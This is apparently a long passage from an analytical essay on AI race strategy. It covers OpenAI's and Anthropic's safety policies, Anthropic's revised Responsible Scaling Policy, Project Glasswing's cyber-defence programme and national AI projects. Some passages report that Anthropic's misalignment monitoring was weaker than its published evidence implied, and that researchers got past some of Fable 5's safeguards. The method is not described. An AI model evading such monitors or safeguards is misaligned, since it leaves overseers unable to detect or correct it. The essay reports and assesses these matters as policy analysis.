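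Anthropic is the obvious candidate for OpenAI's assistance. Amodei, who runs the company, fought to keep the clause, and OpenAI's board once proposed a merger with Anthropic. Yet the two companies were still competing in December 2026. OpenAI can say that it is not behind, that AGI is not close enough or that Anthropic is not the right kind of project, and the clause gives nobody else the authority to overrule OpenAI.

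### Adjusting to a careless rival

The Charter covers the case where a careful rival gets ahead. OpenAI has a separate policy, the Preparedness Framework, for testing models for dangerous abilities, such as helping people make biological weapons, and deciding what safeguards they need. In April 2025, OpenAI added a rule that it may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

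OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger in the world had changed, and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

There is a reasonable argument for such a rule. If anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, strict limits on OpenAI's may inconvenience honest users without stopping many criminals. The argument is weaker for a model that might escape control, because a second such model adds its own danger. The rule also resembles the race model, in which teams cut safety in response to one another. OpenAI must still stay safer than the careless developer, but that developer's standard may be very low.

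The two clauses concern different rivals, so they do not contradict each other. OpenAI could lose its business by helping a careful competitor, whereas relaxing safeguards would save it money and time. Because OpenAI judges whether both clauses' conditions are met, it is much more likely to relax safeguards than to help a competitor.

### Sutskever's company without products

Sutskever helped fire Altman in 2023 and left OpenAI the following May. In June 2024 he founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The company planned to build a safe superintelligence and sell nothing before then. The founders argued that this would protect their work from short-term commercial pressure and the distraction of managing products. They also intended to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead.

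Having no customers gave SSI one less reason to hurry, but it still had investors, and rivals who might finish first. Its plan also gave up most of the influence a careful newcomer can have on competitors, because they cannot copy safety methods they never see. SSI would therefore do good mainly by winning. In the earlier calculation, a newcomer that is twice as safe as its rivals and has a 25% chance of winning lowers total risk by at best 2.5 percentage points. With a 5% chance, the benefit is half a point, and a small increase in the other companies' speed would cancel it.

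Sutskever expressed his own doubts about SSI's plan in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025. He still liked the idea of staying out of the market's "rat race", but said the plan might change for two reasons. Superintelligence could take a long time, and he saw value in having the most powerful AI out in the world, where people could see what it does. He now put more weight on releasing AI gradually, and said he would do so even if SSI kept to its original plan.

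By then SSI had raised about $3 billion and had no product. Sutskever had refused to sell it to Meta, but Gross left for Meta and Sutskever took over as chief executive. His new emphasis on gradual release brought him closer to the position of OpenAI, which he had left. In his 2026 principles, Altman called releasing AI in steps one of the most important things OpenAI had figured out.

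## Anthropic: working at the frontier to change it

Anthropic took nearly the opposite course to SSI. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to found it in 2021, and it sells AI products in direct competition with OpenAI and Google. It hopes to make the whole industry more careful, so its case for entering the race depends more on influencing rivals than on beating them.

### Why a worried company builds AI

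Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) set out the founding argument. The company expected very powerful AI to arrive whatever Anthropic did, perhaps within a decade. It wrote that it might prefer a transition lasting centuries, but had to prepare for the faster one it expected. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, adds that refusing to build the technology would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers.

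Anthropic also argued that useful safety research requires frontier models, the most capable in existence. The most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models, including Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. If future models are very dangerous, researchers will probably need large models to prove it. Access to a rival's product would not be enough, because researchers have to retrain the model and examine its inner workings.

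This argument was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Outsiders can now retrain and examine fairly advanced open-weight models without building their own, but they still can't study how a company trains its newest models, where new faults would first appear. Amodei rejects the pause some people proposed in 2023 because studying the alignment of those weak models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight", which is a reason to study them longer before building the next ones.

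*Core views* admitted that safety might prove essentially unsolvable. In that case, Anthropic's job would be to produce the evidence and help persuade the world to stop. Such a world could look safe until very powerful AI existed, so the company said it should assume it might be in one unless it had sufficient evidence otherwise. It also promised to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability level only if they could meet safety standards.

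Matuschak, in *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, found Anthropic's essay unpersuasive because it did not address incentives. Founders, funders and employees would face enormous pressure to speed up, and Anthropic did not explain how they would resist it or why other laboratories would pay attention to its safety work. The company has since answered the second question at length.

### How the race to the top works

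Anthropic calls its answer a "race to the top", meaning competition that pushes rivals towards safer practices. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and the company's policy documents describe roughly this sequence:

1. Anthropic builds AI carefully and still succeeds commercially, which shows rivals that they can afford to be careful.
2. It publishes its safety techniques, so other companies can adopt them.
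3. Its good practices attract talented staff, and sometimes customers and press attention, so rivals copy the practices to compete.
4. Common practices become voluntary standards and then laws, which also bind companies that would not have copied them.

Amodei's main example of the third step is recruiting. Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom came because it was known for some responsible practice, which he calls X. When such a candidate accepts a job, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in X.

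He does not name any X or any company that changed, so outsiders cannot check the story. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but argues that applicants to Anthropic have to fit its culture, so they may cite X because the company likes to hear it. That would lead rivals to overestimate how much X matters to recruits. The mechanism also works best for practices that recruits notice and rivals can adopt without much sacrifice. A company that would lose its place in the race by copying X has little reason to do so for a few more hires, and only a law is likely to make it change.

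In the same essay, Amodei denies that the race to the top means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". By this account, Anthropic is not pursuing a first-mover strategy against other American companies. But Amodei also writes that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first.

He admits to a "real tension" in the strategy. A leading company can do more to push others to raise their standards, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Anthropic therefore has both safety and commercial reasons to stay ahead, and it is hard for anyone, including its own staff, to tell which are driving a given decision.

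### From second place to the front

Anthropic used to put more weight on not speeding up AI progress. *Core views* said that the company generally did not publish research that made AI more capable for this reason. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research, and began releasing it only once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic gave up the chance to be first by waiting, but this did not prevent a race, because OpenAI started the boom by releasing ChatGPT in November 2022.

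Several people say they received broader assurances in private. Ruben Bloom, who works on the forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him in 2022 that the company was committed not to "push the frontier". The Effective Altruism Forum post *What could be more topical on the EAF than the theory of change and ethics of Anthropic PBC?* claims that the company's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, concedes that most of the evidence for such promises is private and looks ambiguous to outsiders. But Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, has said that talk of not pushing the frontier played a significant part in recruiting people who worried about safety.

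Anthropic later moved up from second place. The forum post dates this change to the release of Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 and says the company never clearly acknowledged a new policy. By April 2026, Mowshowitz considered Anthropic's coding tool and latest model "very clearly the frontier" (*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*).

Nobody has measured how much these releases sped up other companies. They probably had some effect, since a better model takes customers from rivals and shows those rivals what is possible, but the companies were already racing each other. There is better evidence that Anthropic speeds up progress directly. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and that this was starting to happen at Anthropic too.

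### What rivals copied

The best evidence for the race to the top is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic published in September 2023 to set out which dangerous abilities would require which safeguards. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with a similar framework in May 2024. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the research organisation GovAI, reports that eleven other companies had adopted such documents by March 2026, and that the frameworks became a basis for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's rules for advanced AI.

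In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stronger protections against people who try to use its models to make chemical or biological weapons. These protections include classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests and answers. Anthropic (2026) says that some other companies have since built similar classifiers.

Anthropic shares the credit for AI companies' safety frameworks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, developed the idea with Holden Karnofsky before he joined Anthropic, and they promoted it to several companies. Governments were also pressing for frameworks, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish them. Still, Anthropic had already written one, which made it harder for other companies to call the idea impractical. OpenAI and Google DeepMind might have written frameworks anyway, but perhaps later or with less in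 them.

The copies vary in strictness, and companies can also copy each other's exceptions. In October 2024 Anthropic widened a clause that let it lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones. Six months later OpenAI added a rule that would work in much the same way, though it is unknown whether OpenAI took the idea from Anthropic.

### The promise to pause

The most important part of the original policy was Anthropic's promise to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for them. Anthropic dropped this promise on 24 February 2026.

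| Version | What Anthropic promised | When it could go ahead anyway |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | To pause training or delay release until the required safeguards were ready | In an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was close to causing a global catastrophe |
| October 2024 | Not to train or release models without adequate safeguards | If another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards |
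| February 2026 | To keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, and to delay highly capable models if it is clearly ahead or if all its close competitors are demonstrably careful | In most other situations |

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic still describes the stricter safeguards it thinks advanced AI will need, but as recommendations for the whole industry. The company says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It counts a model as highly capable if the model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one.

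The remaining promise to delay is nearly the reverse of OpenAI's promise to stop and assist, which applies only when another project is ahead. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay its own until it can show that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. The promise does not cover a close race in which one rival is careless. In the race model, the pressure to cut corners is strongest in this case, and it is also the most likely case given how small leads are.

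Anthropic's main reason for the change is that total risk depends on all developers. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. The company admitted that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic also said that two of its expectations had failed. It had thought that a model crossing a danger threshold would provide clear evidence it could use to persuade governments and other companies. Instead, its models began to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. Slower experiments took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished. Governments had also acted slowly, and some of the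 safeguards for later models appeared impossible for one company to build. A RAND study had concluded that protection against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible.

Karnofsky, who led the revision, was more enthusiastic about it than the company was in its announcement. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post giving his own views, he wrote that bringing about a voluntary pause was never a core goal of these policies. The company's leaders thought its models might well cross the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to protect the models against state-backed thieves in that time without something like a pause, potentially for years. He therefore thought the old rules distorted risk assessment, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could halt the company, which gave staff a strong reason not to declare it.

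The new policy makes such a declaration easier to make but less useful, since much less follows from it. It is also hard to reconcile with *Core views*, where Anthropic said in 2023 that it should assume the worst unless it had good evidence against it, because in 2026 the company treated ambiguous evidence as a reason not to stop alone.

### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and some said they were ready to pause if they could not keep state-backed hackers out. In 2023 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, rebuked a critic who doubted that the conditions for a pause were clear. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Hubinger replied that he had only meant that the policy set clear conditions, not that the company could never change them. Habryka answered that the real condition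 for a pause was whether Anthropic's leaders thought it was a good idea, because otherwise they would change the policy.

Habryka has the stronger argument here. Rivals and employees can't learn much from a promise that lapses when it becomes hard to keep. Thomas largely agreed, writing that the company and many of its staff, himself included, had made the commitments sound far more binding than they were, and that this showed poor judgement. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression, but points out that the policy always allowed revisions and says he has seen few specific accounts of who promised what to whom. One commenter noted that Karnofsky stands to become very rich through his wife's stake in the company, which is a reason to check his arguments carefully but does not refute them.

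Many critics of the broken promise did not want Anthropic to keep it. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, though for other reasons he would like the company to stop scaling. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to accept it, because they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not have kept. They still think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules. Chris Painter of METR feared that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

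The critics' most practical complaint is that if no company can safely stop alone, Anthropic should have campaigned much harder for rules that would stop everyone. One commenter accused the company of treating political will as something it couldn't influence, when Amodei had spent years publicly dismissing a pause. Anthropic changed course within months. Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown in September and proposed legislation in November, though he still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable.

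In April, Mowshowitz predicted that Anthropic would use its competitors as an excuse to go ahead almost regardless of risk, and promised to admit his mistake if it ever paused for an extended period and gave up something important by doing so. In November, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks without waiting for its rivals to do the same. The delay was short, but it was more than the revised policy required.

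### Is the careful developer careful enough?

The new policy relies on public disclosure instead of the old policy's promise. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models, including some that it uses only internally. The company writes these reports and decides what to leave out, and the policy requires outside review only in limited circumstances.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers February to July. The company raised its rating of the risk posed by misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains. It also disclosed that it had gone eleven months without noticing a gap in the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had presented these protections as one of its policy's main successes. A less open company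 might not have disclosed the failure, but a rival that copied the system might also have reproduced the gap.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave a second opinion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low in July, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also suggested that its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence implied.

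Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Because the veto gave them a reason to be gentle, their criticisms are more credible than their reassurance.

If Anthropic's models are safe mainly because they are not very capable, they will become less safe as the company improves them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November after Anthropic had shared much more private data, gives a reason to expect this soon. METR again found the risk low, but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

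Neither review compares Anthropic with its competitors. Anthropic may well be the most careful of the leading companies, and its willingness to publish unflattering findings supports that view. But METR's doubts make it hard to say how much safer Anthropic's AI is, and so how much the risk would fall if Anthropic won the race.

### A race towards too low a standard

Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic races towards superintelligence to lead the "race to the top", and so encourages others to run in both races. This would be worthwhile if the "top" were safe enough, but he considers it "woefully inadequate", in which case rivals who match Anthropic's practices will still be dangerous and will reach superintelligence sooner. He adds that Anthropic could lead the race to the top even if it were second in the race to superintelligence, as Amodei partly concedes.

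Amodei does not seem to have answered this directly, but his and Karnofsky's stated views suggest a reply. Amodei believes that good choices can make the risks of AI "very small", so he does not think the standard Anthropic is working towards is hopeless. Karnofsky aims to reduce risk a little at a time, and rejects the idea that companies must either become dramatically safer than anyone now plans to be or face almost certain disaster. On that view, an imperfect standard that many companies adopt is worth having. Mowshowitz's response to a similar defence in April was that "reality does not grade on a curve".

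They disagree mainly about how dangerous AI would remain after everyone had copied Anthropic. In the earlier invented example, copying a newcomer's methods cut the risk from rivals' AI from 20% to 16%, so a faster race could add some risk without cancelling the benefit. If the same methods cut the risk only from 90% to 89%, because they did not address the main danger, one added percentage point of risk would cancel the benefit.

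The history of the race to the top gives some support to Mowshowitz's point about second place. In 2023, when OpenAI's models were ahead of its own, Anthropic published the policy that rivals have copied most widely. Leading may help more when a request requires rivals to give something up. Rival chief executives quickly backed Amodei's call for a slower pace once Anthropic was at the front, though endorsing a slowdown is much easier than carrying one out.

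## Project Glasswing: a lead used for defence, and how long leads last

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it did not plan to release to the public. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave it to organisations that maintain widely used software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool. The programme is a small real-world test of the claim that a careful developer can use its lead to protect others.

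### Who took part

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners: the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple, Nvidia and Amazon Web Services, the chip and network suppliers Broadcom and Cisco, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software. Some of the help went to a rival, Google.

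Almost everyone outside the project had to wait for access. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledged that the first group had included few organisations from power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Anthropic added about 150 members in more than 15 countries, many of them from those industries. It estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, so the project's 200 or so members were at most about one in a thousand of that number.

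Outsiders still benefited when a member repaired software they used. A fix to a web browser protects everyone who installs the update. But a hospital with old, custom-made software gains little until somebody examines that software. In October Anthropic moved the members into a larger programme with three levels of access. Security professionals can apply to join it.

### What they found and fixed

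*Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that by 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws (those rated "high" or "critical"). Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

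Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model reported 6,202 flaws that it rated serious. Security firms, and sometimes Anthropic's own staff, checked 1,752 of these. They found that 91% were real and 62% were both real and serious, which implies a total of nearly 3,900 serious flaws. Anthropic had told maintainers about roughly 530, and the maintainers had fixed 75.

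Few flaws had been repaired, partly because little time had passed. Maintainers conventionally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But some maintainers, often volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow its reports because they could not keep up. If Anthropic sent all 530 reports in the 45 days after the launch, it would need about eleven months at that pace to report 3,900 flaws. The actual pace may have been slower, since Anthropic had started scanning before the launch. Users would also still have to install the repairs.

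Companies that fix their own code can move faster. In three weeks, customers of another Anthropic product patched more than 2,100 flaws using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that was already on sale.

### Did the defenders need the restricted model?

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review by the research organisation Epoch AI, examines the public evidence on Mythos Preview's abilities. It distinguishes finding a flaw from exploiting it, which means turning it into a working attack. An attacker needs both skills.

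Mythos Preview was clearly much better at exploiting flaws. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of this skill, into one index. On that index, the model was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI also released in April, was about three months ahead. Some people who had judged the two models equal had relied on an earlier version of Mythos Preview or on tests too easy to separate them.

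The gain in finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was paying for an enormous search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program whose developers had reportedly already used several AI tools. Epoch AI thinks the model was better at finding flaws mostly because it raised fewer false alarms and judged better which flaws mattered. That could still be valuable, since human checking was the main bottleneck.

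So Glasswing's two benefits may have depended on the lead to different degrees. Anthropic withheld the model, which kept attackers from using its unusual skill at exploiting software flaws. The repairs may have depended more on money and attention, which a company without a lead could also have supplied.

### How many months the lead bought

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since 7 April |
|---|---|---|
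| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards | 63 |
| 16 July | The Chinese company Moonshot releases Kimi K3, which is much weaker at exploitation | 100 |
| 7 August | OpenAI cannot rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model | 122 |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, which it rates as critical, with safeguards | 149 |
| 4 November | Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 211 |

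If its safeguards worked, the June release kept Mythos-level hacking ability from the public. Classifiers screened requests to Fable 5 and sent those about hacking to a weaker model. Anthropic kept Mythos 5, the same model without these restrictions on hacking, for Glasswing members. It released Fable 5 only eighteen days after writing, on 22 May, that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for such models. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a general way round the new safeguards, but Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had made progress towards one in a brief test.

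Three days after the release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report in which Amazon researchers got past some of the safeguards. Anthropic found that weaker models could do everything in the report. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a stricter classifier. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. First-mover plans usually assume that the leading developer decides how to use its lead, but governments can overrule that decision.

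OpenAI was the first rival to report a comparable ability. It rates a model "critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said in August that it could not rule this out for Astra, and that it was pausing internal work with the model wherever that work did not meet stricter security rules. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and released the model two days later. Anthropic does not use the same threshold, so OpenAI may have matched Mythos Preview earlier. GPT-5.5 was about four months of normal progress behind Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index, which would have put OpenAI level in early August.

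Open-weight models matter more for protection because users can remove their safeguards. In July, Kimi K3 was well behind the best models. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it on ExploitBench, a set of 41 exploitation tasks. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it scored 32% and never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which the best models achieved on about 20 tasks. The leading American models averaged about 76%, according to The Decoder.

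*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot's next model scored 81% on a hacking test, against 33% for its predecessor, even though Moonshot had removed hacking material from the new model's training. Kimi K3 scored about the same on the two tests, so the tests may be comparable. If they are, an open-weight model had roughly matched July's leading American models by early November.

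On that assumption, defenders had about seven months before anyone could download a model with roughly this ability, and about five months before a rival sold one with safeguards. Seven months was enough for large companies to repair much of their own code, but not for Anthropic to report all the open-source flaws at its May pace.

### Other measurements of leads

| Comparison | What the figure measures | Lead |
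|---|---|---|
| Between companies | Amodei's own judgement | "Rarely more than a few months" |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, hacking | Difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's index, in months of normal progress | About 4 months |
| Closed and open-weight models, hacking | Time between the releases of equally capable models, from UK AISI's tests | 4 to 7 months |
| Closed and open-weight models, various abilities | Casper and Mindermann's estimate of how far open-weight models trail the frontier | 3 to 12 months |

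UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that open-weight models trailed the frontier in hacking by 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, and that the gap had since narrowed. The best open-weight model it tested in mid-2026, GLM-5.2, matched a closed model released four months earlier on short tasks and one released almost seven months earlier on long simulated attacks. The institute calls this gap "preparation time" for defenders. It warns that its results do not show whether open-weight models will soon repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview.

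Both open-weight models in that comparison, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, are Chinese, and the closed ones are American. The figures therefore cannot separate the gap between countries from the gap between open and closed models. A Chinese company could also have a stronger model that it has not released.

The size of the American lead over China also depends on the skill being measured. Kimi K3 came out five weeks after Fable 5 and consistently ranked in the top three on Moonshot's published benchmarks. Fortune (2026) reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable until early 2027. But Kimi K3 scored less than half as much as the leading American models on exploitation. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, suggests that open-weight models can look strong but generalise less well than closed ones. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind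 Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that by December, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

Most of these figures compare models that outsiders can test, so they can miss a lead that a company keeps private.

### How much distillation explains

By distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, a follower can acquire some of the leader's abilities without repeating all of the leader's research. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. In September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, of doing this on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

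People disagree about how much distillation has helped narrow the gap. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation in July as a standard technique.

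Kimi K3's uneven results fit the American view fairly well. Fable 5's classifiers blocked answers about hacking, so a company copying that model would have learned little about exploitation from it. But K3 could also have been weak at exploitation because Moonshot had trained it less on that skill. Within about three months, Moonshot's next model was far better. The company says it removed hacking data from its reinforcement-learning environments, where models learn by trial and error, so it seems to have had ways to teach hacking that did not depend entirely on copying.

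If distillation is the main reason Chinese companies are catching up, every public release helps rivals, and withholding a model or blocking suspicious requests could extend the lead by months. Anthropic tries to block distillation by sending suspected requests to a weaker model. If Chinese companies are catching up mainly through their own research, these measures will extend the lead by much less.

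### Protection without stopping anyone

Glasswing was very different from a pivotal act. Its members joined by choice, it dealt with one kind of danger for part of the world's software, and its advantage shrank as rivals caught up. It did not stop any company from building a dangerous model, and Anthropic did not try to. It was closer to the defensive technology that Buterin favours, and a temporary lead gave defenders the first chance to use it.

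Moonshot decided to remove hacking data, saying it did not want to release open weights that extended "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). The decision might be an example of the race to the top, but Moonshot also had domestic reasons to be careful, because China had proposed export controls on AI hacking tools the week before. The company still defended open weights as a way for more organisations to secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Glasswing's small membership had left many such organisations without help.

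Software suits this strategy unusually well because users who install a fix stay protected after the lead has gone. Defences against a new pathogen would take much longer to make and distribute, so a seven-month lead might be too short. More secure software could also make it harder for a misaligned AI to break into other systems, but it would not make the AI safe.

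## National projects and the threat of sabotage

The US government restricted Anthropic's best models only after the company had released them. Some strategists want governments to take charge of AI development much earlier, so that a democratic country reaches superintelligence first. A national lead could be larger than a company's, because a government can pool the talent and chips of all its companies. Such a lead could also provoke a rival state into sabotage or war.

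### The case for a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a national project in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays he published in June 2024. In one of them, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be militarily decisive. He compares this advantage to that of the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, which had technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's and lost 292 soldiers while killing between 20,000 and 50,000. He argues that superintelligent researchers might compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a short lead in AI would produce a much longer one in weapons. He thinks even a nuclear arsenal would not protect the country that was behind, because better sensors could find its submarines and better defences could stop its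 missiles.

Aschenbrenner expects China to be a serious competitor. It builds power stations much faster than the United States, and it could steal research or finished models from American laboratories, whose security he considers very poor. He fears that if China won, its leaders could make their rule permanent, because robotic soldiers and police would never rebel.

Aschenbrenner's argument about safety would apply to any careful country. Developers may have to stop at the most dangerous stage to check that they can still control their AI, and only a country that is well ahead can do so without falling behind. In his example of a six-month delay, a country with a two-year lead would still be 18 months ahead, but one with a two-month lead would be four months behind.

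He thinks a treaty would be too easy to break. Cold War arms control left both sides with thousands of warheads, so neither gained much by secretly building more. In AI, a secret project might produce a decisive advantage within months. He therefore wants the United States and its allies to pull clearly ahead first and then offer China a deal. They would promise not to interfere in its affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

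In *The Project*, another essay in the series, Aschenbrenner predicts that the leading American laboratories will more or less voluntarily merge into a government-led effort by 2027 or 2028. They might work for it as defence contractors do. He argues that no private company can keep out Chinese spies, and that the most powerful weapon in history should not be left to a chief executive. A government might manage the project badly, but he considers private control worse.

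Governments have begun to intervene, as he predicted, but as of December 2026 the leading laboratories are still competing companies. A bigger problem for his plan is that American models are months ahead of Chinese ones on most measures, so a six-month delay would use up most or all of the lead.

### Amodei's entente

Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed a more diplomatic version in October 2024, called an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would secure the supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly and keep key resources from its adversaries. It would use AI to become militarily superior, while offering the benefits of AI to any country that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the competition and accepting the same offer.

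The coalition would need only a temporary lead if it used that time to win others over. In the earlier race model, sharing the benefits makes a race safer and threatening rivals makes it more dangerous. The entente does both, so its effect depends on whether its adversaries believe the promise to share or the threat.

Amodei called the strategy his "current guess" and warned that AI does not naturally favour democracy. His company, Anthropic, still wants democracies to lead, and wrote in 2026 that export controls and limits on distillation could give them a "commanding lead by 2028" and avoid a close race with China. If these measures worked that well, they would also provide the lead that Aschenbrenner's plan lacks.

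### The Manhattan trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments know it. They argue that the same assumptions that are supposed to justify a race also make it extremely dangerous.

If superintelligence can disable a country's nuclear deterrent, that country has good reason to attack the project before it succeeds. It might try a limited attack, hoping that the United States would not risk nuclear war in response. Katzke and Futerman see three ways for an American project to avoid this danger, none of them attractive:

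- China does not understand what superintelligence could do. In that case it is not racing, and the United States has no need to race either.
- The United States hides how close it is. This would be hard, because a rival can watch its power use, supply chains and researchers.
- China expects to win. It would expect this only in a very close race, which leaves no time for safety.

Espionage makes the problem worse. If China can steal American research, the lead disappears. If it cannot, it has more reason to attack.

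Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely people are to lose control of a superintelligence. But they point out that AI can give one country a decisive advantage only if it improves too fast for others to catch up or intervene. Safety researchers would then have very little time to develop new methods, and existing methods might fail on a far more capable system.

Aschenbrenner wrote that countries would have tremendous incentives to strike first, and he wanted to offer China a deal partly to prevent a last attempt at sabotage. But he would make the offer once it was clear that the United States would win, when China would have the most reason to attack and little reason to trust an American promise that nobody could enforce afterwards.

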